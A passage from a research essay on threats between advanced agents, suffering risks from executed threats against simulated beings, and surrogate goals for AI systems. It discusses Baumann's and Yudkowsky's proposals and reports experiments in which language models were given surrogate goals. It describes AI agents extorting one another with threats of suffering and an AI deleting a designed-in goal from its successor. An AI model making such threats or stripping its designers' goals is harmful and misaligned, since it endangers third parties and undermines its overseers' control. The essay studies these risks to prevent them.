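| Occasions on which one agent could threaten another with suffering | Rough estimates of how much space a civilisation could settle, but none of how many powerful agents there will be | Possibly far more occasions, if the universe is large enough |
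| Share of occasions that lead to a threat | Human extortion and war, and a few games between language models | No observations; causal agents would make no threats |
| Share of threats that targets refuse | The same human cases and games | No observations; what counts is whether the threatener predicts refusal |
| Share of refusals that lead to execution | Human cases, which may not apply to agents that can bind themselves | No observations |
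| Resources spent on each execution | None | None |
| Suffering per unit of resources | Humans and animals show what is possible at least, but not at most | The same |

Suppose there are 1,000 occasions for a threat, and threateners make one on 10% of them. Targets refuse 20% of the threats, and threateners execute a quarter of the refused threats, which makes five executions. If each uses 0.01% of all resources, executed threats use 0.05% in total. These numbers are invented, and errors in them multiply. If each of the five inputs could be three times higher or lower, the highest total would be about 59,000 times the lowest.

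We also shouldn't estimate each factor separately and multiply the averages, because whether an agent makes a threat can depend on whether the target would refuse. Suppose the target would always give in on half of the occasions and always refuse on the other half, and the threatener makes threats only on the first half. No threats are refused, but multiplying the averages would imply that a quarter of the occasions end in refusal. We need the share of refusals among threats that agents actually make, which depends on how well threateners predict their targets.

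In a very large universe, the total number of executed acausal threats could be huge even if they were extremely rare. But the total amounts of happiness and other suffering would be huge too. So for most comparisons, the share of resources that goes to executing threats is more informative than the total number executed.

### Simulated beings as victims

The last two factors depend heavily on who the victims are. A threatener would have to capture or raise biological victims, but it could create simulated ones, copy them as often as it liked and run them faster than any brain. Bostrom's early remark on threats referred to victims of this kind. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, likewise suggests that agents might run simulations full of suffering to make their threats credible.

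Such simulations might fit into a small physical space, or run on computers that outsiders can't inspect, so other agents would struggle to stop them. They might also contain worse suffering than any animal has ever felt. Biology limits how intense suffering can be and what forms it takes, and Saad sees no reason to think these limits are near the worst suffering possible. Saad makes both points about sadists, but they apply equally to threateners.

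Simulated victims are especially useful to a distant threatener because it has to produce the suffering in its own region. It could use animals instead, though probably not on the same scale.

The victims might even be copies of the target. Saad, drawing on work by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a benign version of this idea in which someone simulates many agents with cruel impulses and punishes those that act on them. A powerful sadist then has reason to suspect that it is in such a simulation, so it behaves better.

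A threatener could use the same method. Suppose Alice runs 999 copies of Bob whose experiences match his. If Bob thinks he is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, he will think it 99.9% likely that he is a copy. He might then concede out of self-interest, even if he cares nothing about strangers. This would widen the range of possible targets, but Alice would need an extremely accurate model of Bob. Some philosophers also reject the rule that Bob should consider each possibility equally likely.

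Threats against simulated beings can cause suffering only if computations can suffer. Whether anyone would make such threats depends on whether the target believes that computations can suffer, because otherwise it has no reason to concede. The threatener has to expect the target to believe this but doesn't have to believe it too. If the target wrongly believes that computations can suffer, it may give up resources to protect nobody, and carrying out the threat would waste resources without hurting anyone. If the target wrongly believes that they can't suffer, threateners have no reason to use simulated victims against it.

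Partial doubt about whether simulated beings can suffer may lead to more suffering than certainty either way. If Bob thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that they can, Alice can compensate by threatening to create ten times as many. If Alice is distant, she must also guess how doubtful Bob is.

Experts disagree about whether computations can suffer. DiGiovanni calls the view that digital minds could suffer philosophically controversial, and Saad notes that there is no consensus on any theory of consciousness. Some philosophers think a close enough simulation of a brain would be conscious because it would reproduce the processes on which consciousness depends. Others think simulated beings would not be conscious.

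In 2023 the philosopher Saad gave a probability of about 60% that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. This is one person's judgement, and it depends on engineering as well as philosophy. If such simulations become feasible, Saad sees a 75% chance that somebody will run at least thousands of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 45%, but that covers simulations run for any purpose, including research, work and entertainment. Saad gives no separate figure for threats.

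### How executed threats would affect the value of the future

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine how much executed threats would matter on different moral views. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, published the essay, which also appears in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). Moorhouse and MacAskill want to know how likely a surviving civilisation is to reach a "mostly-great" future, which they define as having at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

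They place much of their hope in trade between people with different values. For example, people with fairly ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want and leave all the other reachable galaxies to a small group of utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

Threats could spoil this. Suppose Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources for uses that he thinks worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. She could instead threaten to destroy something he values, or to stop producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this second kind of threat because threatening to cause harm generally gives her more leverage for the same resources. They point out that people with the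 correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody executed a threat.

Their conclusions depend on how a moral view adds up good and bad. On an unbounded view, twice as much good is always twice as valuable. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good the future can be, so extra good things eventually add almost nothing. Some bounded views subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result (joint aggregation). Others apply the limit to the good alone and then subtract the bad, which may or may not have its own limit (separate aggregation).

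For illustration, suppose that a future contains 10,000 units of good and 1,000 units of bad from executed threats. Where a view limits value, the limit is 100 for good or −100 for bad. Where bad "counts heavily", each unit of bad cancels 20 units of good. The table compares this future's score on each view with what Moorhouse and MacAskill expect if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

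| View | Is a mostly-great future likely? | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bad does not count heavily | Likely | 100, the maximum |
| Bounded, joint, bad counts heavily | Unlikely | −100, or −10,000 with no lower limit |
| Bounded, separate, with a lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely; value is zero at most | 0 |
| Bounded, separate, with no lower limit or a very distant one | Unlikely; value is probably negative | −900 with no lower limit |
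| Unbounded, bad does not count heavily | Uncertain | 9,000 |
| Unbounded, bad counts heavily | Unlikely | −10,000 |

On unbounded views, the future may fall short even without threats, because people who always want more resources, and want to use them in very particular ways, have little to gain from trading with one another. On bounded views, preventing threats would make a mostly-great future much more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that executed threats could make some futures worse than extinction, and they conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

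This is a good argument that executed threats would matter if they happened on a meaningful scale, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how likely that is, and they say they haven't studied the subject in much depth. If a billionth of all cosmic resources went to executed threats, it would hardly matter on the unbounded views or those that aggregate jointly, unless suffering counted for vastly more than happiness. But it might be disastrous on the views that aggregate separately, because they limit how much the good can count but respond to the absolute amount of suffering. A billionth of all cosmic resources is still an enormous amount.

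Most of this analysis also applies to agents without contact, because suffering is just as bad when it happens far from the target. The main exception is law, since nobody could enforce it between distant agents. Even for groups in contact, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that those with different values could agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevents harmful threats. It is hard to say exactly where pressure becomes a threat. For example, existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her.

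Bounded views can also give strange results in a very large universe. If a view counts everything that exists, other civilisations may already have produced enough good and bad to reach both limits. An executed threat would then make no difference to the total, however much its victims suffered.

### How heavily suffering counts

The arithmetic is simplest on an unbounded view. Suppose that executed threats use a share f of all resources and that everything else produces good. The suffering from one unit of resources outweighs the good from another by a factor of w. The net value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then

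(1 − f) − wf.

If a share f of the future is bad, and bad counts w times as much as good, the future's net value is (1 − f) − wf, relative to 1 for an entirely good future. This reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + w). MacAskill gives the example of a 1% share. If good and bad count equally, the future loses 2% of its value. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future's value is slightly negative in this formula.

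The formula assumes, very optimistically, that all the other resources do as much good as possible. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve, on average, only about 5–10% of the value it could, according to Forethought. If the other resources produced only a tenth of the good they could, a much smaller share of resources spent on executed threats would bring the total to zero.

| Weight of suffering (w) | Share that brings the total to zero if everything else is ideal | Share if everything else produces a tenth as much good |
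|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

The right value of w depends partly on facts and partly on ethics. If suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, w is high even for someone who thinks that equal amounts of the two matter equally. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty between moral theories, bad things should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. MacAskill still suspects, but is far from certain, that improving good futures generally deserves priority over preventing s-risks, partly because people will probably miss opportunities to do good more often than they create something terrible. The forum post discussed earlier gives a far higher personal exchange rate of 300 million to one, at which using about three billionths of all resources to produce suffering would bring the total to zero.

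For people who think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, no finite weight on that suffering is enough. Less extreme views can lead to similar conclusions in large populations. DiGiovanni says people commonly think that each extra happy life adds less value as the population grows, but that an extra miserable life is just as bad however many there already are. This is close to the views in the earlier table that limit the good but not the bad.

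### Threats need only win the concession

The formula treats f and w as independent, but a threatener that wants to win the concession as cheaply as possible would link them. Suppose that conceding would cost Bob an amount D by his own values, and that he expects Alice to execute with probability q if he refuses. He has reason to concede if she threatens a harm H large enough that

qH > D.

Alice therefore has no reason to threaten much more than D/q. If she executes as often as Bob expects, the average harm from each refusal is q × D/q = D, about as much as Bob would have lost by conceding.

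This result doesn't depend on w, how strongly Bob feels about suffering. If he cares about it 100 times as much, Alice can make the same threat with a hundredth as much suffering. Suppose she demands a tenth of everything Bob values. If he refuses, the harm to him will average about a tenth of everything he values, whether w is 1 or 100. A single execution can be far worse than that average. If she executes after only one refusal in ten, she has to threaten harm as bad for Bob as losing everything he values. But executions are rarer when each one is worse, so it would be a mistake to combine a high w with a fixed f and conclude that disaster is likely.

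Even the average harm could be much larger. For example, if 1,000 threateners each demand a hundredth of what Bob values and he refuses them all, the total harm could be worth ten times everything he values. This seems most likely when threats are made without contact, because many more agents could then threaten him.

Bob may also be too sceptical. If he thinks there is only a 1% chance that Alice exists and would follow through, she has to threaten 100 times as much harm. If his estimate is accurate, such an Alice exists in only 1% of cases, so the average is still D. But if she is more likely to exist and follow through than he thinks, the average is higher. Distant agents have good reason to doubt one another, so any threats they make might be very large.

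The calculation also measures harm by Bob's values. If he cares only a little about suffering, Alice must threaten a great deal of it to move him, and someone who cares more will think the result much worse than he does. Alice would often do better to threaten something else that he values. But if she misjudges what he cares about, or can't find a threat that takes fewer resources to carry out, threatening a fairly indifferent target could lead to more suffering than threatening a compassionate one. And if she is spiteful, she may create more suffering than the threat requires.

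### Small probabilities of extreme harm

No published probability seems to cover executed threats alone. Christiano's earlier guess that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction covers s-risks of every kind, and he gave no calculation for it. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very unlikely: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future for other purposes. But as technology improves, any agent that does have a reason to cause suffering will be able to cause more of it.

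Even if executed threats are very unlikely, multiplying their probability by an astronomical harm can give a large expected harm. Some people distrust such calculations, and their standard example is Pascal's mugging. In the version described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to return an infinite amount of money tomorrow. If there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected gain from paying is infinite, yet paying seems absurd. One solution is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero, but it is hard to say whether the cutoff should be one in a million, one in a trillion or somewhere else.

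The Center for Reducing Suffering, a suffering-focused group, replies that the probability of an s-risk is not small enough to ignore, although nobody can calculate it precisely. Astronomical suffering could come about in many separate ways. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, factory farming could still spread through space. With ten independent dangers that each had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10%.

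That is a reasonable defence of work on s-risks as a whole, but it does little to support work on executed threats, which are only one of the dangers. A disastrous threat also requires several conditions to hold together. If there were five, and each had a one-in-ten chance given the ones before, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. Acausal threats add further conditions, such as an agent that lets non-causal connections guide its choices.

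There may be no fully satisfactory way to treat such small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better.
- It is timid, and allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
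- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Another approach is to limit how much any outcome can count in a decision, so that a harm with a small enough probability cannot dominate the decision, however large the harm is. But *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that this approach, combined with a view that adds up value across people, can lead to choosing options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

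How an agent treats tiny probabilities also affects whether others can threaten it. If Bob gives them full weight, Alice can make up for his doubt by threatening more harm, as long as she has the resources. He might even feel pressure from agents that almost certainly don't exist. If he ignores probabilities below one in a million, threateners he considers less likely than that can't influence him, and any that predicted this would have no reason to try. He could also reason that for every agent that punishes refusal, there might be another that punishes concession. Unless he has reason to think one kind is more common, their threats cancel out.

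People can care about s-risks without relying on these calculations. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives great moral importance to severe suffering but draws on the ethics of risk instead of adding up expected value. Relevant factors include whether the people exposed to a risk have consented, and whether they or others stand to benefit. For example, it seems acceptable to drive a little less cautiously to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, despite a slightly higher risk to pedestrians. Doing the same only to make somebody's pleasure more intense seems wrong.

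Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction or create future happiness only in ways that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists. If it doesn't, the first part of the earlier formula disappears, because the future contains no good to weigh against the suffering.

This approach is relevant to threats because a threatener's victims are usually third parties who never consented and have nothing to gain. Knutsson lists ideas that favour revenge or carrying out threats among the plausible risk factors for s-risks. It is less clear whether the target, Bob, also imposes a risk. He exposes others to harm if his refusal leads Alice to act, but Alice creates the victims, and Knutsson leaves open how far failing to prevent a harm counts as imposing a risk.

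## Giving AI systems a surrogate goal

Since even capable agents may sometimes carry out threats, some researchers have sought to make an executed threat nearly harmless. Their main proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an added goal of no value to the people the AI serves. If threateners target that goal, carrying out the threat produces something pointless instead of suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann coined the term in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

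### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could lead to such an outcome, so that no simple fault could turn one design into the other.

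An AI that contains a complete description of human values violates this principle. If V measures how good an outcome is by those values, reversing one sign would turn an AI that maximises V into one that minimises it. The description also helps a threatener, because the most effective threat against the AI is to bring about the outcome with the lowest V.

Yudkowsky wants AI designs kept far from any that would cause outcomes worse than extinction, but he thinks the same distance from extinction itself is unattainable. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the error. But an AI with most simple goals would kill us and do nothing worse. To do worse, it would have to single out particular terrible outcomes, and designers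 may be able to stay well away from the few goals that do this.

One apparent fix is to add a second term, W, to the AI's values. Under W, the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless string of characters on paper. If a fault reversed the AI's values, the AI would fill the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would threaten to write the string.

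Yudkowsky thinks this fails because the AI would have a reason to remove W. Nobody would ever write the string if the AI had no aversion to it, so the AI could prevent the string from being written by leaving W out of its successor. He considers instead choosing an event that we don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that removing W would no longer prevent it. The designers would then have to weight W so that the AI put only a little effort into preventing the event and didn't neglect V. That balance may be hard to find, since an AI that gave W very little weight would not attract threats that target W.

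He prefers that early AIs never represent human values completely, and especially not the parts about what is worse than death. Such an AI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people could label death and everything worse than death the same way. A threatener might know exactly what humans fear most, but the AI would not respond more strongly to a threat of that outcome than to a threat of death. This should also work against a distant threatener whose model of the AI is accurate enough to show that it doesn't distinguish worse outcomes from death. But an AI that can't recognise the worst outcomes can't do much to stop others from causing them.

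### The platinum sphere

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* develops the decoy idea in more detail. Suppose Bob wants money but wants to stay alive even more, so Alice can threaten to kill him. Bob changes his goals so that he also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Bob refuses her demand and she makes it, he is horrified, but he is still alive.

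Humans probably can't change their goals like this, although Baumann suggests that anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book may be similar. AI developers could include a surrogate goal from the start. Even with a surrogate goal, Bob may still lose resources by conceding, and Alice may grow more powerful by extorting him.

Baumann first requires that the surrogate goal not interfere with Bob's other goals. A platinum sphere of that size practically never occurs by chance, so Bob can normally ignore it, and he could make it rarer still by specifying its temperature or an irregular shape. Baumann finds it more elegant to keep the goal dormant, so that Bob minds the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. This would also stop him from wasting effort guarding the world's platinum.

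Alice should also have no reason to threaten the sphere and Bob's life together. If his surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both his life and that goal. Even if the goals were unrelated, she might combine the two threats to put more pressure on him. Baumann therefore suggests that Bob should mind larger spheres more, without limit, so that Alice can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

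Third, Bob's new goal must be credible, because Alice bases her threat on what she believes he cares about. If she thinks the new goal is a trick, she will threaten his life as before, which leaves him no worse off than if he had not changed. Once he has changed, he has a reason to hide it, since he now dreads the sphere, so it is easier for him to announce the change beforehand. Advanced AIs might be able to verify each other's goals by running faithful simulations.

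Making a surrogate goal credible can interfere with an agent's original goals. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that we often learn what others value by watching what they do. Bob avoids death every day but never does anything about spheres, so Alice has much better evidence that he values his life than that he cares about spheres. He could convince her by spending some resources on preventing spheres, but the paper counts this as a drawback of the method. An AI whose goals others could inspect would not need to spend these resources.

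Finally, the change should not affect how attractive it is to threaten Bob. If it makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish him by harming what he originally valued, to discourage such changes. He will face more threats if it makes them more attractive. This balance is hard to maintain, since better mining might make platinum cheap, or other industries might use it all up. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes harder or easier to threaten under the same conditions as the original goal.

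Baumann also replies to Yudkowsky's objection. Bob might want to delete his surrogate goal, or protect it with a second surrogate, but he could prevent this by also caring about keeping his new values. Baumann admits it is unclear how best to implement this, since Bob might later discover a good reason to change his values. An updateless agent would not have to modify itself. It could keep its original values and follow a policy of treating threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to its life. It would have no reason to delete this policy, because the policy protects what it really values. This seems the better reply, but the agent has to keep making concessions to prevent something it knows is harmless.

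### Two excellent outcomes

Baumann goes further and imagines a surrogate goal of preventing something wonderful. Alice would then threaten to bring it about, and everyone except the AI would be glad if she followed through. Baumann considers this version particularly fragile, partly because the AI would have to avoid opposing the wonderful outcome when nobody was threatening to cause it.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a related design after Robert Miles asked whether any utility function gives good results when an AI maximises it without giving bad results when an AI minimises it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Armstrong's answer, which Baumann quotes, uses two excellent outcomes, B₁ and B₂:

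- U(B₁) = 1
- U(B₂) = −1
- U = 0 for every other outcome

An AI that maximises U brings about B₁, and if a fault reverses the sign of U, it brings about B₂. Armstrong adds that this depends on which probabilistic combinations of outcomes the AI can produce.

That condition matters because U assigns the same value to an ordinary world and a world full of torture. The AI would therefore choose a plan that has a 60% chance of B₁ and otherwise leads to torture over one that has a 59% chance of B₁ and otherwise leaves the world as it is.

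The design also leaves some reason to threaten suffering. If B₁ has to be free of suffering everywhere, Alice can threaten to create some, which would lower U from 1 to 0. She would gain nothing by threatening more than the minimum needed. A designer could instead define both outcomes by what happens in the AI's own region. A distant Alice then could not affect U, but the AI would be indifferent to suffering outside its region.

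Armstrong has also suggested cutting off an AI's utility function at a certain level, so that the AI treats all outcomes below that level as equally bad. Alice could then no longer overcome the AI's doubts by threatening ever greater harm.

### Making the surrogate the better target

If Bob cares exactly as much about the surrogate as about his original goal, Alice has no reason to target one over the other. One way to give her a reason is to make Bob slightly less likely to give in to threats against his original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an incompetent threatener might overlook the surrogate, and Bob would then respond to a real threat differently than he otherwise would.

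DiGiovanni describes an alternative called concession equivalence. Bob's policy is α-concession-equivalent if he is just as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against his original goal that would be α times as bad for Alice to carry out. He can follow such a policy without changing his preferences in general. If α is slightly above 1, Alice has a small incentive to choose the surrogate threat.

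Suppose Alice loses 1.00 if she executes a surrogate threat and 1.05 if she executes an original threat, so α is 1.05. Bob has a 20% chance of conceding to either threat, and Alice gains 10 if he does.

| | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from concessions | 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 |
| Average cost of executions | 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84 | 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.80 |
| Alice's average result | 1.16 | 1.20 |

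Alice therefore chooses the surrogate. She still executes 80% of her threats, but the executions no longer harm anything Bob originally valued. If Bob loses 10 by conceding and would lose 100 if the original threat were executed, his average loss per threat falls from 82 to 2. Both sides are better off, so this is a safe Pareto improvement, provided nothing else about their behaviour changes.

Alice might make slightly more threats. She needs Bob to concede at least 9.5% of the time to break even at a cost of 1.05, but only 9.1% at a cost of 1.00. If he concedes 9.3% of the time, the surrogate goal exposes him to threats that she would not otherwise make.

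A small incentive is not enough if Alice doubts that the surrogate goal is genuine. If she sees a 10% chance that Bob is pretending and would never concede to a surrogate threat, her chance of success falls to 18%, and she prefers the surrogate only if she loses less than about 0.78 by executing the threat. If the chance of pretence is 20%, the loss must be below about 0.52. Above 42%, she would rather threaten the original goal even if she lost nothing by executing the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni allows for a larger α to compensate threateners for some doubt, but judging by these numbers, it seems unable to make up for much.

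### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models care about people burning money, in what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all much older than those available when the paper appeared in 2026. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spend money on spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same amount. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it would have given in to the threat to spread rumours.

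Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust their prompts before testing.

The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was an instruction that explained the surrogate goal. Another trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the right behaviour. The most elaborate used three separate prompts. The model first checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then decided how to respond from the rewritten version alone. This separation keeps the knowledge that the threat is harmless from making the model more stubborn.

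Training matched the original behaviour best, with the three prompts close behind and the simple instruction far worse. The researchers also checked for interference in 1,216 situations where money might burn for some other reason. The three prompts changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, training by about 9%, and the simple instruction by slightly over 5% if the model reasoned first and over 10% if it did not. The results favour the three prompts, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it answered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

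So a surrogate goal doesn't have to interfere much with an AI's other behaviour, at least in simple cases. In the experiments, the models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could answer hostile advertisements with its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also didn't test whether a threatener would believe that the AI had the surrogate goal and choose to target it. The three-prompt method needs a message to rewrite, so in this form it wouldn't work for a threat that the target can only infer.

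### Costs that only the threatener knows

Bob may design a surrogate goal that looks slightly easier to threaten, while Alice knows something that makes the original goal easier for her to threaten. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two payoffs that only Alice knows, one from executing a threat against the original goal and one from executing a threat against the surrogate. She chooses the target with the higher payoff.

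The benefit to Bob is p × T × P, where p is the chance that the threatener carries out her threat, T is the harm he would suffer from an original threat, and P is the chance that she prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. The drawback is that she can demand more if the threat is easier to carry out. For a fully credible threat, Baumann puts this loss at half the average amount by which the surrogate payoff exceeds the original one, counting the excess as zero when the surrogate payoff is lower.

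Baumann's example assumes that both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the surrogate payoff is higher by μ on average. The table uses these assumptions for a fully credible threat with a 10% chance of execution.

| μ | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss | Net benefit if T = 10 | Net benefit if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
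| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.3 |

Bob has to give up some bargaining power to deflect nearly all threats. He does better with a surrogate that deflects only about half of them when the harm is moderate, but a generous surrogate is worth the loss when the harm is very large. If executed threats could cause astronomical suffering, this objection therefore affects how the surrogate should work more than whether to use one.

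Some harms are also difficult to imitate. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a punch, which may knock you unconscious and stop you from fighting back. A light tap on the chest can't do that, however much you claim to hate it. This is a serious problem when carrying out the threat would weaken the target. It matters less for a threat to torture simulated beings, because their suffering doesn't make Bob less able to act.

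### Many agents with overlapping values

Suppose Bob's relatives also want him to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. Baumann points out that Alice may then prefer to threaten Bob's life, because that pressures the whole family, while a threat to make his sphere pressures only him. The same problem would affect threats of suffering, since one threat could influence every agent that cares about suffering.

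The relatives could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but agents whose values overlap only partly might not want to, because they could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else. Baumann proposes that all agents use a shared rule that preserves the distances between goals, so that agents with similar goals get similar surrogates and agents with very different goals get very different ones.

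Nobody has worked out such a rule, and agents might have reasons to break it. An agent might choose a rarer surrogate to receive fewer threats, or a common one because the others who shared it were powerful enough to forbid threats against it. Baumann says we would need to understand threats among many agents much better to know how this would turn out.

### Whether everything else would stay the same

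In the example of concession equivalence, Bob's AI gives in to a fifth of threats both before and after it adopts a surrogate goal. Critics consider this unrealistic, because once Bob knows that carrying out a threat will harm nothing he cares about, he would rather have an AI that always refuses. He might train it to be more stubborn or choose the most stubborn of several AIs, perhaps without admitting why. Even if no developer did this deliberately, stubborn AIs would lose less to threats, so developers might gradually favour them.

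Alice would then lose 1 on every surrogate threat. If she noticed, she might go back to threatening what Bob really values. The surrogate goal would then have made things worse, because his AI would now be more likely to refuse.

One reply is that an AI that really hates the sphere has no wish to bargain more stubbornly over it. The temptation to make it more stubborn comes from someone who doesn't share the surrogate goal but still controls how the AI bargains. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that the order of decisions may matter. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding on its demands has something to lose if a threat is carried out, but if the demands come first, whoever sets them may have nothing to lose.

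A surrogate goal works best for an AI that adopts it and then makes all later decisions itself, and less well for a company that keeps retraining its AI. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's warning that someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime.

Without contact, Bob can't profit by secretly making his AI more stubborn if Alice predicts him accurately. But if she predicts only what agents like him usually do, he could free-ride on their reputation for taking the surrogate goal seriously. If many of them reasoned like this, they would no longer deserve that reputation, and if Alice understood this, she would threaten suffering instead.

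### Telling threats from trade

A dormant surrogate goal requires the AI to recognise threats. Suppose a manufacturer needs a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across for a machine and offers to use a different size if Bob pays the extra cost. This is a trade, because the manufacturer would have made the sphere anyway. Alice, who has no use for a sphere, could send Bob the same offer as a threat.

If Bob mistakes Alice's threat for a trade, his surrogate goal doesn't take effect and he ignores her, so she has a reason to threaten his original goal. If he mistakes the manufacturer's offer for a threat, he may pay to prevent something harmless. The second mistake is less serious, and it should be very rare if the surrogate is something nobody would otherwise make. Baumann thinks training AIs to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem in its own right.

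If Bob is far from Alice, he receives no offer to classify. An unusual surrogate could help him too, because he would have little reason to expect a distant agent to make such an object except as part of a threat. However, Alice would find an unusual surrogate harder to predict.

### Whether a surrogate goal could work without contact

No published work seems to settle whether surrogate goals could deflect acausal threats. Baumann's remarks about simulation, shared surrogates and updateless agents suggest when surrogate goals might work, but it is an inference that the remarks apply to agents that have no contact with each other.

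If Alice can model Bob in detail, she can discover his surrogate goal without any contact with him. Bob could not fake his interest in the sphere or keep it secret from her.

More likely, Alice knows only what agents like Bob tend to value. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a similar problem in a fist fight. Your opponent aims at your face because people generally hate being hit there, and they won't believe that you alone mind a tap on the chest more. A surrogate goal would have to be common in the whole population before it could protect anyone.

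The earlier numbers give an idea of how common the surrogate goal must be. Suppose every agent in the population would concede to a threat of suffering 20% of the time, but only those with a particular surrogate goal would ever concede to a threat against it. Alice then does better by threatening suffering unless at least 58% of them share that goal, even if she loses nothing by executing the surrogate threat. Bob could change this only if his choice to adopt the goal were linked to the choices of many similar agents.

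They would also have to choose the same surrogate without talking to one another. Baumann suggests that agents who can't communicate may need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the others to choose it. The sphere would be a poor choice, because nobody would guess 42.82 cm, and distant agents may not use centimetres. Wasting resources might be a better one. Oesterheld and colleagues used burned money in their experiments, and a distant Alice could similarly use up resources without producing anything. She could do this in any region, and Bob would not need to know how much platinum there was where she lived. She could also use up exactly as many resources as the original threat would have taken.

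Waste has its own difficulties as a surrogate. Waste is common, so Bob would have to mind it only when it resulted from a threat. He would also have to mind wasted resources as much as the suffering Alice could have created with them. And distant agents might settle on some other focal point, or on none.

Even if Alice guesses the right surrogate, she will probably be less sure that Bob cares about it than that he cares about suffering. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows how much this could matter. In one example, the threatener knows how vulnerable the original goal is but has only a rough estimate for the surrogate. She does very badly if the target turns out to be almost invulnerable, and gains little from extra vulnerability beyond a certain level.

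| Typical error in her estimate for the surrogate | How vulnerable the surrogate must seem, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| A factor of 2.7 | 1.6 times |
| A factor of 7.4 | 7.4 times |
| A factor of 20 | 90 times |

The second column gives the middle of her range of estimates. Bob would lose a great deal of bargaining power by making a surrogate seem 90 times as vulnerable, if he could do it at all. Baumann doesn't claim that real threateners have preferences like these. A threatener that gained disproportionately from very vulnerable targets could even find the uncertainty attractive. But distant agents are likely to be very uncertain about each other, so a surrogate that is only slightly easier to threaten may not be enough.

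Baumann's remarks about updateless agents are more encouraging, because an updateless Bob can make the surrogate goal part of the policy that Alice predicts. If he would make crystal for Alice in a fifth of cases to prevent suffering, he would make it just as often to prevent waste. He would have to follow through, because she would predict any plan to stop.

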